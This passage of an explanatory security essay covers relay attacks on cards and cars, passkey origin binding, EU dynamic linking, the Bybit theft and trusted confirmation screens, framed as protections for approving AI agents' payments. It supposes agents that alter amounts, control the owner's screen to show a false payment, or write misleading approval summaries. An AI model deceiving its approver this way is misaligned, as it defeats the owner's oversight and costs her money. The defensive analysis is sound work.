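Payment companies took up the idea slowly. According to Chothia, Boureanu and Chen, Mastercard's Relay Resistance Protocol grew out of an academic proposal called PaySafe. The reader and the card exchange nonces, the reader times the exchange, and it compares the result with limits that the card supplies. If three attempts take too long, the reader rejects the payment. The protocol has been in the specifications since 2016. As of 2022, Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022), in *Practical EMV relay protection*, knew of no commercial reader or customer's card that used it. (EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, is the common standard for card payments.)

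Mastercard's protocol times whole messages in the payment software, the approach that Hancke and Kuhn had warned against. Boureanu and colleagues built the first implementation and found it practical for stopping relays with delays as long as those researchers had demonstrated up to then. Radu and colleagues, a team with two of the same members, later found that a test card's response time changed noticeably with its position over the reader. Because customers hold their cards at different distances and angles, a relayed card in the best position could answer as promptly as a genuine one in the worst, and the difference on the test card was large enough to make a relay possible. The two results are compatible because relay equipment has become faster since the first study, but they suggest that the protocol has only a thin margin for telling relayed cards from genuine ones.

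Visa proposed a different countermeasure, which ties data from the card's low-level radio exchange to the payment but doesn't time the exchange. Radu and colleagues defeated it with standard phones, one of them modified. Visa replied that the proposal was meant to stop relays with unmodified phones.

In the same study, Radu and colleagues made payments of up to £1,000 at ordinary shop readers from a locked iPhone with a Visa card, without the owner's approval. A phone normally requires a fingerprint, a face scan or a passcode before it pays, which makes relays much less useful to a thief. Apple and Samsung had relaxed this requirement at ticket gates so that passengers could pay without unlocking their phones. Apple suggested that Visa add fraud checks, Visa suggested that Apple change its phones, and neither had made a fix by the time of publication.

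Radu and colleagues proposed a replacement, L1RP, that moves the timed exchange from the payment software down to the radio protocol, where response times are shorter and vary less. L1RP includes the exchanged data in the card's authentication of the payment, to tie the timing to the card making the payment. They checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws in protocols. The designers' own undated project page, *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, reports that Mastercard and EMVCo, the consortium that maintains the EMV standard, have accepted L1RP, and that it is being integrated into the international standard for contactless cards. The page doesn't establish that any shop uses the protocol.

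Tamarin's approval also has to be read alongside the physics. Coppola, Camurati and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, estimate how long a relay each protection would fail to notice. They distinguish relays that decode and resend messages, which costs processing time, from relays that pass on the raw signal with almost no delay. The figures are orders of magnitude, and they come from the designers of the best-scoring entry:

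| Protection | Timing uncertainty | Undetected relay that decodes messages | Undetected relay of the raw signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard's protocol | milliseconds | kilometres | about 100 km |
| L1RP | microseconds | none | kilometres |
| PURE | nanoseconds | none | 50 cm |

PURE uses the ultra-wideband radios that Apple, Samsung and Google put in some of their phones and watches. The card software on the phone and the terminal agree on a shared key, use it to measure the distance between them, and then authenticate the key exchange together with the transaction details. Like the signature in Brands and Chaum's protocol, this last step ensures that a measurement counts only for the exchange in which it was made. In tests, the measurement added 41 milliseconds to a payment that takes about 630 milliseconds.

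Ultra-wideband alone is not enough. Coppola and colleagues note that other researchers had already tricked widely used chips into measuring too short a distance, so they had to add their own method of detecting the first part of a signal. They calculate that this reduces the known attack's chance of success to $2^{-48}$. They don't consider attacks by dishonest merchants with registered terminals, because they say investigators could trace the money. If either the card or the terminal lacks ultra-wideband, the two use the existing procedure, so plastic cards, which lack it, get no added protection.

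### Cards and cars in 2026

In 2007 the British banks knew of no relay fraud against their cards, but by 2026 police were investigating it. *Dutch Police Arrest Two Over NFC Relay Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that police arrested two people in October on suspicion of stealing more than $400,000. (NFC is the short-range radio in contactless cards and phones.) The suspects phoned their victims and persuaded them to install an app and scan their own cards, which police treat as a form of bank-helpdesk fraud. *Los ataques NFC crecen un 188% en 2026* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that NFC-based attacks on Android phones rose by 188 per cent. That count includes more than relays, and the headline also describes victims who were talked into transferring the money themselves.

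Distance bounding could help against some of these attacks. If a victim scans a card at home and an accomplice uses the relayed signal at a terminal elsewhere, a terminal that measured the distance properly would refuse the transaction because the card is too far away. The card or phone would have to support the measurement, and the bank would have to stop accepting payments without it. Distance bounding can't detect fraud in which the victim makes the transfer herself, because her device is where it should be.

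Cars have made more progress. The German automobile club ADAC has tested keyless cars for relay weaknesses for ten years. Autorevue's *Keyless Go* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of the 850 vehicles ADAC has examined are now better protected, and about 30 per cent still need improvement. These figures cover only the tested cars, so they don't show how many vulnerable cars are on the road. Since 2018 or 2019, a growing number of manufacturers have used ultra-wideband to measure the key's actual distance, which can stop the kind of relay that ADAC tests. More new cars also accept a smartphone as the key, but ADAC doesn't yet have enough evidence to judge how secure these phone keys are in general.

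## If distance is no help, what can tie an approval to its context?

Measuring the distance to a car key is useful because the car should open only when the key is beside it. An online approval has no correct distance, since the shop owner can legitimately approve the 100-euro payment from her desk, a train or another country. The bank needs to know that she meant her answer for this bank and this payment. Two widely used technologies put that information into the answer itself. A passkey signs the address of the website that requested the approval, and European payment codes depend on the amount and the payee.

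### Why timing fails when a person has to answer

Suppose the owner takes five seconds to read the request and tap yes. If the bank treated all five seconds as the signal's round-trip travel time, it could conclude only that she was within 750,000 kilometres, nearly twice the distance to the Moon. Light travels the width of the Earth in about 0.04 seconds, so the time someone takes to read a request before approving it is long enough to relay it anywhere on the planet.

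Subtracting her reading time would help only if the bank knew it precisely. A relay through cables to the opposite side of the world and back adds roughly a fifth of a second, so the bank could detect it only if her response time varied by less than that from one request to the next. People's response times vary far more. The response times of the car keys that Francillon and colleagues measured varied by less than half a millisecond, which was still too much for timing to reveal a relay.

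The bank could let the customer take as long as she likes and then time only her phone's response, which varies much less than hers. This works at a shop counter, where the phone should be right next to the terminal. Over the internet, traffic changes the delay by milliseconds, and each millisecond of uncertainty in the timing adds 150 kilometres of uncertainty to the distance. Even an exact distance would help little if the bank doesn't know where the customer should be.

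With an AI agent, there may be no distance to detect. The gang in the restaurant fraud needed a radio link across town because Alice and the jeweller were in different places. An agent on the owner's computer is already between her and the bank, and her phone may be lying next to the keyboard. A perfect measurement from phone to computer would then give half a metre, which wouldn't help identify the payment the computer had asked the phone to approve.

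### What survives: expiry, touch and short-range links

Some weaker measures related to distance bounding are still useful. The simplest is the expiry time that Kodathala and colleagues attach to every approval. If the bank accepts an answer for only two minutes, an agent cannot save it to use next week. But software can pass on an answer in a fraction of a second, well within that limit, and the limit has to be long enough for a person to read the request.

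A device's signature can also show that somebody touched the device. Passkeys use a web standard called Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, in which the signed data include a marker for a touch or similar gesture. A second marker records whether the device checked a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. If the device is a separate security key with a physical button, software on the computer can request a signature but cannot press the button, so an agent can't collect signatures while the owner is asleep. But the marker doesn't show whether she had the printing firm's invoice or something else in mind when she pressed the button.

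Short-range radio gives a rough check that two devices are near each other. To sign in on a laptop with a passkey stored on a phone, the user typically scans a QR code on the laptop's screen, and the laptop must then pick up a Bluetooth signal from the phone. Most of the remaining messages can travel over the internet. The Bluetooth step makes it much harder for a distant attacker to sign in by sending someone a QR code to scan, because the attacker's computer is out of range of the phone. The step doesn't time anything, so it offers none of the guarantees of distance bounding. More importantly for agents, the computer that passes this check may be the one the agent controls.

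All three checks make an attack less convenient, and an approval step can reasonably use them together. But none of them ties the answer to a particular website or payment.

### How a passkey names the website

A relay succeeds when the honest party's answer is the same no matter who collects it. Alice's card gave the restaurant 45, which was also the answer the jeweller needed. Origin binding makes the answers differ by including the collector's address in each one.

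When the bank's website sends a passkey challenge, the browser adds the origin, which is essentially the address of the site that made the request, and the owner's device signs the result. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the signature covers the device's own data together with a digest of the challenge and the origin. In outline, with the same symbols as before,

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(\text{device data},\ H(\text{challenge},\ \text{origin})\big).$$

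Suppose the bank's address is bank.example and a criminal has built a copy of its site at bank-help.example. The owner follows a link to the copy. The criminal's software then connects to the real bank, receives a genuine challenge and passes it to her browser, just as in the restaurant and jeweller example. But if her device signs, it signs a digest of data that includes bank-help.example, and the bank rejects the response because the address is not its own. If the criminal substitutes the correct address, the signature no longer matches the data.

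In practice the attempt usually ends sooner. A passkey works only for the site it belongs to, so the browser can't use the bank's passkey on the copy, even if the owner doesn't notice the wrong address.

Bengio and colleagues had dismissed mutual identification as a remedy because the conspirators could forward the extra messages too. This objection doesn't apply to origin binding, for two reasons. First, the browser verifies the site's name. Before loading the page, it checks a digital certificate, a signed statement that links the address to a public key, and the site has to prove that it holds the corresponding private key. The criminal holds a key for bank-help.example but not for bank.example. Second, the signed answer includes the name, so the bank can see it, whereas the answer from Alice's card gave the jeweller no information about where she was.

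This also supplies the name of the intended partner, which Bellare and Rogaway assumed in their definition. Someone who only relays messages between the owner's browser and the real bank still does no harm, but someone who gets her to talk to one site cannot make her answer count at another by copying it.

### One-time codes and phishing resistance

A six-digit code from a text message or an authenticator app has no such protection. The code is the same whether the owner types it into the bank's real page or a criminal's copy. The criminal's software can forward it to the bank while it is still valid, so the bank receives a correct, recent and unused code. Keeping the code secret beforehand doesn't help, because the victim reveals it while it is still useful.

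Adding a password does not change this. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a password and a one-time code typed into the same fake page amount to a single factor against whoever runs that page. Independence matters more than the number of factors. Two factors are independent if obtaining one does not help the attacker obtain the other.

NIST, the US standards agency, made this distinction part of its 2025 guidelines on digital identity. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* defines a method as phishing-resistant if the protocol itself keeps secrets and valid answers from an impostor, without relying on the user's vigilance. Codes that people type don't qualify, however random or short-lived, because typing doesn't tie a code to a particular session. NIST requires phishing resistance at the highest of its three assurance levels.

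Federal News Network's *NIST SP 800-63-4*, written about the draft, lists two accepted ways to do this: channel binding and verifier name binding. Passkeys use verifier name binding, which makes the answer depend on the site's name. Channel binding ties the answer to one encrypted connection. A criminal in the middle has two connections, one to the victim and one to the bank, so an answer tied to the first is invalid on the second.

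However, phishing resistance protects logins, and a login is a poor substitute for an approval. Suppose the owner uses her passkey on the genuine bank site and an agent then works in the same browser, at the right address. If the agent enters 1,000 euros instead of 100 and the bank asks for another passkey signature over a plain nonce, the owner's device will sign with the correct origin. The bank will accept the signature, which ties her approval to the bank but not to the invoice.

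### Dynamic linking and the 100-euro invoice

European payment law addresses the missing part through dynamic linking, which it requires for remote payments. This adds to strong customer authentication, which the law generally requires for online payments and which combines at least two of something the customer knows, has or is. Kodathala and colleagues summarise the 2018 technical standards for dynamic linking as three requirements: the authentication code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both while authenticating, and a change to either must invalidate the code.

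The rule leaves the choice of mathematics to the bank. One way to meet it is for the owner's banking app to receive the payment details along with a nonce, display "100 euros to the printing firm", and, once she agrees, compute a code from all three with a key that only the app and the bank hold:

$$a = F_k(n,\ 100.00,\ \text{printing firm's account}).$$

Here $F_k$ is a keyed function whose output nobody can predict without $k$. As with the digest earlier, the bank recomputes the code from the payment it is about to make and refuses if the two codes differ.

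Suppose the owner has seen and approved the payment, and the agent or someone else tries to use her code. The outcomes are as follows:

| Payment that reaches the bank | Is her code valid? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 100 euros to the printing firm | Yes | Amount and payee match |
| 1,000 euros to the printing firm | No | The amount differs |
| 100 euros to a different account | No | The payee differs |
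| 100 euros to the printing firm, for another invoice | Yes, unless the bank links more than the law's minimum | The reference isn't one of the two linked details |
| 100 euros to a criminal's account that a false invoice gave as the firm's, and that she approved | Yes | The code matches what she approved |

Dynamic linking prevents laundering in the second and third rows. It would also stop the restaurant relay, just as mixing the bill into the answer from Alice's card would have. The nonce is still needed to prevent replays.

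The gap in the fourth row is modest for a payment, because the right firm still gets the right sum, but it is large for other things that agents do. Most of what matters about a payment fits into two fields, so a legislator could name them. An email has recipients, blind copies, attachments and body text, and the effect of a command that deletes files may depend on what the folder contains at the time. Kodathala and colleagues extend the European rule so that an approval has to commit to the complete effect of an action.

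No form of binding can fix the case in the last row. The owner was wrong about whose account it was, and the code binds her approval to that account.

### The regulation that will replace the current rules

The EU is replacing its payment directive with a regulation (the PSR) and a new directive. Dynamic linking remains almost unchanged. The April 2026 compromise text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires authentication for remote payment orders to link the transaction to "a specific amount and a specific payee". This also applies when a customer pays through a payment initiation service, a regulated company that places the order for her. When a customer pays by holding a phone near a shop terminal and the phone needs the internet to authenticate, companies may use other security measures that have an identical effect.

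The text also sets conditions for payments that nobody approves one at a time. Suppose the printing firm bills the shop owner every month. Her bank may pay without asking her each time if the firm requests the transfer under an agreement that sets out how often and how much it may collect, including when the amount can vary. She must have agreed that her bank will pay on those terms, and setting up the agreement requires strong authentication. This resembles a standing approval for an agent, except that the law requires written limits. How much those limits protect her depends on how tightly the two parties set them, because an agreement that lets the amount vary widely gives her little protection.

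Strong authentication will also apply to other risky actions, such as raising a spending limit or changing contact details online, but the linking requirement covers only payment orders. The European Banking Authority (EBA) will draft exemptions based on factors such as the level of risk, the amount and whether the payment recurs. A bank may still choose to authenticate when an exemption applies.

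None of this is law yet. The EU institutions reached a deal in November 2025, and Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation by 50 votes to 2 on 5 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. Berryman explained a few days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) that the text still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication, though the committee's chair had said she would recommend accepting it unamended. The rules will take effect in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian agency dispatch on the Council's vote. They will therefore apply from 2028 at the earliest, and until then the existing version of dynamic linking applies.

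### What the fraud figures show

Payments are one of the few fields where a binding rule has been in force across many countries long enough to leave a statistical trace. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which the banking authority wrote with the European Central Bank, covers the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, with a few gaps in the data). Reported fraud came to 4.2 billion euros in 2024, 17 per cent more than the year before. Relative to everything people paid it was stable, at about 20 euros in every million. Cards and credit transfers, which are payments from one bank account to another, look very different:

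| 2024 | Cards | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €1.3 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Change from 2023 | up 4% | up 24% |
| Fraud per million euros paid | about €330 | about €10 |
| Share of losses that customers bore | 38% | about 85% |

The evidence that authentication works comes mainly from cards. In most card fraud the criminal places the order directly, often with stolen card details, so asking the real customer for a fresh answer should help. The rate of card fraud was about 17 times higher for payments with a party outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required, than for domestic payments. The EBA and ECB read this as a sign that the requirements help.

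That reading is plausible, but the factor of 17 concerns strong authentication as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of dynamic linking to the amount and payee from that of the second factor. Foreign merchants also differ from domestic ones in other ways. Criminals who hold stolen European card numbers have good reason to spend them where nobody asks for authentication, so part of the gap may reflect fraud that moved rather than fraud that the rules prevented. No figure in the report counts the payments that failed because someone had altered the amount or the payee.

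Credit transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without. The EBA and ECB think this is probably because banks apply strong authentication to larger and riskier transfers. They also advise caution about trends, since the data cover only three years and some submissions were incomplete or misclassified.

Manipulation of the payer, in which a criminal talks the customer into making or approving the payment, accounted for more than half of the value of fraudulent transfers. That is at least 1.25 billion euros, about as much as all card fraud. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) notes that the share rose sharply from 2023 to 2024, and describes customers who "authenticate correctly and still send money to criminals".

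The EBA (2025) makes the same distinction in its announcement of the report. Strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud that dominated when the rules came in, but newer fraud often avoids it by targeting exempt payments or manipulating legitimate customers into authenticating. The EBA says such scams are the main reason customers bore some 85 per cent of the 2.2 billion euros lost through credit transfers.

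These figures are about human criminals and human customers, so they don't show how often agents will deceive their owners. They do suggest that once binding prevents attackers from changing a payment after approval, they will try to get the wrong payment approved in the first place. An agent that has read a false invoice could pass the mistake on to the shop owner without intending to deceive her, in the same helpful tone it uses for genuine invoices.

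The new regulation therefore adds a defence that doesn't depend on what the customer believes. The Council of the EU's text requires the payer's bank to monitor each transaction before executing it, based on earlier payments and account access. The bank must consider factors including the amount, known fraud scenarios and signs of malicious software during authentication. A bank that fails to monitor is liable if the payer loses money. The shop owner's bank might therefore query a familiar supplier's new account number even though her code is valid. However, monitoring only estimates risk, and a fraudulent payment for an ordinary amount may not stand out.

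### The assumption that the owner's device is honest

Passkeys and dynamic linking both rely on the owner's equipment to report the context accurately. With a passkey, the browser supplies the address that the device signs. This works against a fake website, because the criminal controls the site but not the browser. An attacker who also controls the browser can supply a false address, and the signature will still be valid because the device signs whatever data it receives.

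Dynamic linking similarly depends on the screen. The code protects the owner only if the device computes it from the same amount and payee she reads there.

For ordinary phishing and card theft, it is reasonable to assume that the user's device is trustworthy, though the monitoring rules on malicious software show that legislators know this assumption can fail. The assumption is much riskier with agents. The criminal behind bank-help.example has to lure the owner to the wrong site from outside her computer, while an agent may already be operating her browser with her permission. Breckenridge and colleagues go further and assume that the agent controls the whole platform.

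Kodathala and colleagues address this by stating which devices they trust. They assume that the agent's entire computer is hostile and that the owner's phone and the separate machine that checks approvals are honest. They do not consider a compromised phone. They add that a passkey stored on the agent's machine, or a one-time-code secret the agent can read, ordinarily counts as something the owner "has" but gives no independence from the agent. An approval on a phone can keep the protection of dynamic linking even when the agent runs the laptop, as long as the phone gets the payment details from the bank and the agent has no control over the phone. If the owner later connects the same agent to her phone to handle her messages, the phone may no longer be outside the agent's control, even though the bank's procedure and her codes look the same.

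## Does the approver see what will be carried out?

A person approves the words on a screen, but her device signs data that may not match them. If an agent controls the screen, the shop owner can read "100 euros to the printing firm" while her device signs a payment of 1,000 euros to somebody else. Engineers call the requirement that the displayed words match the signed data "what you see is what you sign".

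### Signing at an untrusted terminal

People cannot encrypt messages or compute digital signatures in their heads, so they need a machine to do it. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues pointed out in *Authentication and Delegation with Smart-cards* (1990) that most systems of the time therefore forced users to trust whatever computer they sat down at. A public terminal in a hotel, for example, could use a password typed into it to impersonate the user later.

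Their ideal solution was a smart card with its own keyboard, display and clock. The terminal first proves its identity to the card, and the card confirms this on its own display. The traveller then types his PIN on the card's keyboard, so the terminal can't read it. The card then signs a certificate that lets the terminal act for him for a limited time, for example to work with his remote files for the next hour.

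This protects his PIN and his key, but during that hour he still depends on the terminal's screen to see what the terminal is doing with his files. The certificate resembles a standing approval for an agent. To approve each action separately, he would have to read each one on the card.

Abadi and colleagues also saw that the user and the terminal must know not only each other's names but also that they are communicating through a particular keyboard and display, with nobody malicious in between. Nobody sold such a card at the time, so much of their report deals with cheaper cards and the extra trust these require. For instance, a card without a clock can't check whether a certificate has expired, which makes replays possible.

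### A valid signature on the wrong payment

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the Danish security company Cryptomathic coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* defines it as the ability to show that what a signer reads on the screen is authentic, and that she can sign only if nobody has tampered with the document.

Let $m$ be the payment that the owner's device signs and $R(m)$ the text that an honest program would display for it. The principle requires the screen to show $R(m)$. An attacker who controls the screen can show $R(m')$, the text for a harmless payment $m'$, and pass $m$ to the device. The owner agrees, the device signs the digest of $m$ with the bank's nonce, and the bank's check succeeds because $m$ is the payment the bank is about to make. The signature doesn't depend on what the owner saw, so a longer key or a better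 algorithm would not prevent the attack. It might leave her worse off in a dispute, because the bank would have stronger evidence that she approved $m$.

A confirmation button has the same limitation. Breckenridge and colleagues observe that pressing it conveys a single bit, which records that the person agreed but not what they agreed to. If the screen misstates the action, the owner is in the same position as Alice at the restaurant, who looked at a bill while her card authorized the purchase of a diamond.

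Even a screen that hasn't been tampered with doesn't fully ensure that "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call this slogan "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees the bits she signs, only one of their possible representations. A German reader takes "1.000 euros" to mean a thousand euros, while a British reader might take it to mean one. Two programs can also display the same file differently.

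It helps to protect a document's display rules from tampering, as well as its contents. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* addresses this for XML, which stores data separately from the instructions for laying it out. His approach includes signing those instructions, called stylesheets, so that an attacker can't change a document's appearance by substituting different ones.

### The Bybit theft

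On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer, and the exchange lost about 1.5 billion dollars, mostly in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Bybit kept the ether in a cold wallet, which holds its signing keys offline. At least three people had to sign to move it, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025).

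Bybit (2025) announced the same day that its staff had been making a scheduled transfer to a hot wallet, which stays online for everyday business. The attackers had masked the signing interface and altered the logic of the smart contract, the program that governs the sending wallet. The signatures therefore gave the attackers control of that wallet, and more than 400,000 ether and ether-backed tokens went to an unidentified address.

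Much of the public evidence about what the signers saw comes from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* quotes him as saying that all the signers saw the masked interface, with the correct destination and web address. Zhou was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said in a livestream two hours after the theft that the transaction data on the page had also looked right. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that employees noticed the problem only after the money was gone.

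The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hacking activity that the FBI calls TraderTraitor. Its loss estimate is close to Bybit's, while several other accounts put the loss nearer $1.4 billion.

The signing page belonged to Safe, an outside wallet provider. Six days after the theft, Bybit (2025) reported that attackers had gained access to Safe's systems and used them to deceive the signers. Two forensic firms hired by Bybit found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. Bybit had an interest in that finding, although it says that Safe's own statement agreed.

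The false display came from the genuine site, so signers who checked the web address found the right one. Origin binding would not have helped, since a passkey tied to that address would still have produced a valid signature. The staff read a description of one transaction but signed another, which the network carried out. Their signatures were fresh and genuine, so nobody had to relay an old approval or alter a signed transaction.

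### Would more approvers have helped?

Companies require several signatures so that neither a thief who steals one key nor one corrupt employee can move the money. But each extra signer protects against a false display only if that person has a different source of information.

Suppose that a display is false one time in a hundred, and that anyone with a true display would spot a bad transaction. If $k$ approvers use independent displays, the chance that all of them see a false one is $q^k$, where $q$ is the chance for each display. With three approvers it is

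$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

If all three approvers read the same display, the chance is still one in a hundred, and adding more approvers would not change it. Bybit's signers shared a display in this way. When Zhou added the last signature, he could see from the earlier ones that his colleagues had agreed, but they had relied on the same page he did.

Separate computers don't guarantee independence either, because an attacker can target each of them. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks, and its post *How to Prevent the Next $1.5B Bybit Hack* cites the theft from the lending platform Radiant Capital. Radiant needed signatures from only three of its 11 authorised signers. Attackers compromised three signers, who then approved transactions that malware had altered.

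The size of the group is also a poor measure of safety. At Radiant, any three of 11 signers were enough, which allowed 165 possible groups. If each signer independently had a one-in-ten chance of being deceived, the chance that at least three were deceived would be about 9 per cent. With only three signers, all of whom had to sign, it would be 0.1 per cent. Adding eight signers without requiring more signatures makes it easier to get a signature when someone is on holiday, but it also gives an attacker more people to choose from.

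If two managers must approve an agent's payment and both read the request on a page that the agent controls, the second approval adds little protection against a false description. It would add much more if one of them read the payment details on a device that received them directly from the bank.

### Devices with their own screens

Hardware wallets come close to the card that Abadi and colleagues imagined. They are small devices that keep a signing key off the computer and have their own screen and a way to confirm transactions. Ledger, which makes them, says its customers can check a transaction on that screen instead of on a computer or phone that may be compromised.

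Breckenridge and colleagues call a display trusted if the agent cannot show the person a request that appears to come from the trusted device, whether by covering the real request or imitating it. The screens of hardware wallets and of the handheld card readers that some banks use qualify. A browser tab on the agent's computer doesn't, because the agent can copy any page exactly. Text messages and emails don't qualify either, because their sender is easy to fake. A phone qualifies only under certain conditions, including that the service can verify which app is drawing the screen and that the operating system is intact.

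An ordinary security key has a button but no screen, so the owner has to look at the computer to find out what she is approving. The trustworthy part of the arrangement collects her answer, while the part that asks the question may belong to the agent. (Breckenridge and colleagues also prove that an approval needs some trusted device or place outside the agent's control.)

The Bybit signers had separate devices but, according to the Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on them. This is evidence that a second screen isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong. That depends on whether a careful signer could have recognised the transaction from what such a device displays.

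### Making transactions readable

Even a careful signer often cannot tell what they are approving. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), a guide from a security consultancy, shows the kind of data that a hardware wallet may have to display, a long string of digits and letters that only software can interpret. Even if the wallet displays every character correctly, the user has to rely on the computer to interpret them, although the wallet was supposed to remove the need to trust that computer. Approving such data is known as blind signing.

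Trail of Bits argues that an informed signer needs to know the amount, the destination, the type of operation, and risks such as giving somebody else permission to act on her behalf. Knowing about such permission is particularly important because a transaction that moves no money when it is signed can still let another person move money later.

Ethereum's developers have published standards to address this problem. EIP-712 gives the data a structure with named fields, so a wallet can show "recipient" and "amount" instead of an unbroken string. Labelled values can still be hard to understand. For example, a contract that counts in millionths records 100 tokens as 100,000,000. EIP-7730 adds a file that specifies how the wallet should display each field, including where the decimal point goes, and what to call the operation.

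These files reduce the burden on the signer, but the signer then has to trust the files too. If a file labels a transfer of control as an ordinary payment, even a wallet that works correctly will display a false description. The wallet therefore needs to get the file from a source that the attacker can't alter, and somebody has to check that the file describes the contract correctly. The same problem led Scheibelhofer to sign stylesheets.

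People disagree about who should write what appears on the device. Security Boulevard's opinion piece *Who's to Blame for Bybit?* (2025) blames wallet makers for restricting how outside developers can display transactions. It suggests that Safe could have written a companion app for hardware wallets that would have alerted the signers. That might have worked if the app had already been on the devices and out of the attackers' reach. But the attackers had entered Safe's systems, so an app that took its descriptions from those systems could have repeated the same falsehood. Letting developers explain complex transactions is useful if the explanation doesn't share a point of failure with the page it is meant to check.

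The industry had reason to act before the Bybit theft. Blockworks' *Bybit attack shows 'fundamental' need for institutional-grade security* reports that Ledger's users lost roughly 600,000 dollars in an attack about two years earlier, and that Ledger then moved away from blind signing. Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* reports that the exchange completed nine security audits within a month of the theft and adopted more than 50 new measures. Bybit maintains that it had been following the industry's best practices at the time of the theft.

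### Android Protected Confirmation

Most people won't carry a second device to approve their agent's purchases, but many already have a phone. In October 2018, Google introduced a feature that made part of the phone behave like a separate device. An isolated area of its hardware takes control of the screen while the user makes a decision. Danisevskis (2018), in *Android Protected Confirmation*, called the feature the first major programming interface of its kind in a mobile operating system. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, it provides a high degree of confidence in the user's approval even if an attacker has compromised Android itself.

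For the shop owner's invoice, it would work like this:

1. Her banking app creates a signing key that the phone will use only for text she has confirmed. The bank checks a certificate to verify this restriction.
2. The bank sends a nonce, and the app asks the phone to display "Pay 100 euros to the printing firm?"
3. The isolated software shows the sentence and waits for her answer.
4. If she agrees, the phone produces a record containing the sentence and the nonce, and the key signs it.
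5. The bank checks the signature, the nonce and the sentence before it pays.

The signed record contains the words she saw. In outline, the phone computes

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(n,\ \text{displayed text}),$$

so if an agent made the app display a different sentence, the bank would receive that sentence and could refuse. This goes a long way towards answering Lioy and colleagues' objection, because little interpretation remains between the signed data and the screen.

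The bank still has to do the last check correctly, because an app can attach extra data that the user doesn't see. Google's *Android Protected Confirmation* warns that the user has confirmed only the displayed text. If that text contained an amount of 100 euros and the hidden data contained 1,000, a bank that used the hidden data would act on an amount the user hadn't confirmed. Google's reference page *ConfirmationPrompt* suggests that the service generate the expected sentence itself and compare it with the one the user confirmed.

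The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation implementation* required phone makers to ensure that the main operating system could not imitate a press of the confirmation button and that no notification could cover the request. The phone had to ignore input for at least the first second, in case the request appeared just as the user was tapping something else. If the text didn't fit on the screen, the phone had to cancel the transaction. That rule suits a payment, but an agent's 200-line script or long email could not fit.

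The feature never became common. Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una proteccion de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported in January 2024 that Google was considering retiring it and that it had barely spread beyond the company's own Pixel phones. A change to Android's code, copied in an independent version of the system, gives the reasons (OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*). Phone makers found it expensive to maintain the large amount of display code specific to each device, and few app developers used the feature. Developers had other ways to confirm a user's intent, which the change's author concedes are less secure but more widespread.

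A common alternative is a key that works only after a fingerprint or face check. Breckenridge and colleagues use one in their Android app, and explain that the secure hardware receives confirmation that the check succeeded but no information about what was on the screen. The app and the operating system have to link the check to the displayed request. An agent that had compromised the operating system could therefore show the owner a false request and obtain a genuine fingerprint check.

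Breckenridge and colleagues describe Protected Confirmation as deprecated, meaning developers should no longer build on it, but Google has not clearly withdrawn it. A later code change, *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, removed the deprecation warning and called it an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Google updated its *ConfirmationPrompt* page in February 2026 without marking the feature as deprecated, and its *Android Security Paper* (2026) still lists the feature as optional. Even so, a bank can't depend on a feature that most of its customers' phones may lack.

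Google warns that the prompts may be unavailable while accessibility services are running. These services help people with disabilities use their phones, but Breckenridge and colleagues note that phone agents also commonly use them to operate other apps. An owner who installs an agent might therefore lose access to the protected screen.

### When the agent describes its own request

An agent that can't draw on a trusted screen may still be able to choose the text the screen displays. World, a project that verifies that online users are human, offers a package for approving agents' actions. Breckenridge and colleagues found that World's app shows a description written by the agent, and that nothing ties this description to the resulting proof of approval.

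An approver can be misled even if the agent doesn't lie. In a talk at a November 2026 conference of OWASP, a software security organisation, Vajha (2026) warned that a person may approve a tidy summary and miss the full values of the tool call, the source of the data or the effects of the action. Vajha's checklist for reviewing approval steps includes identifying what should never depend only on the model's summary.

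In a safer design, ordinary software outside the agent's control writes the request from the tool call. For the invoice, it could take the payee's account and the amount from the payment the bank is about to execute, and add that the owner has never paid this account before. The agent could still offer its own explanation, clearly separated from these facts. Kodathala and colleagues compared agent-written requests with requests rendered independently.

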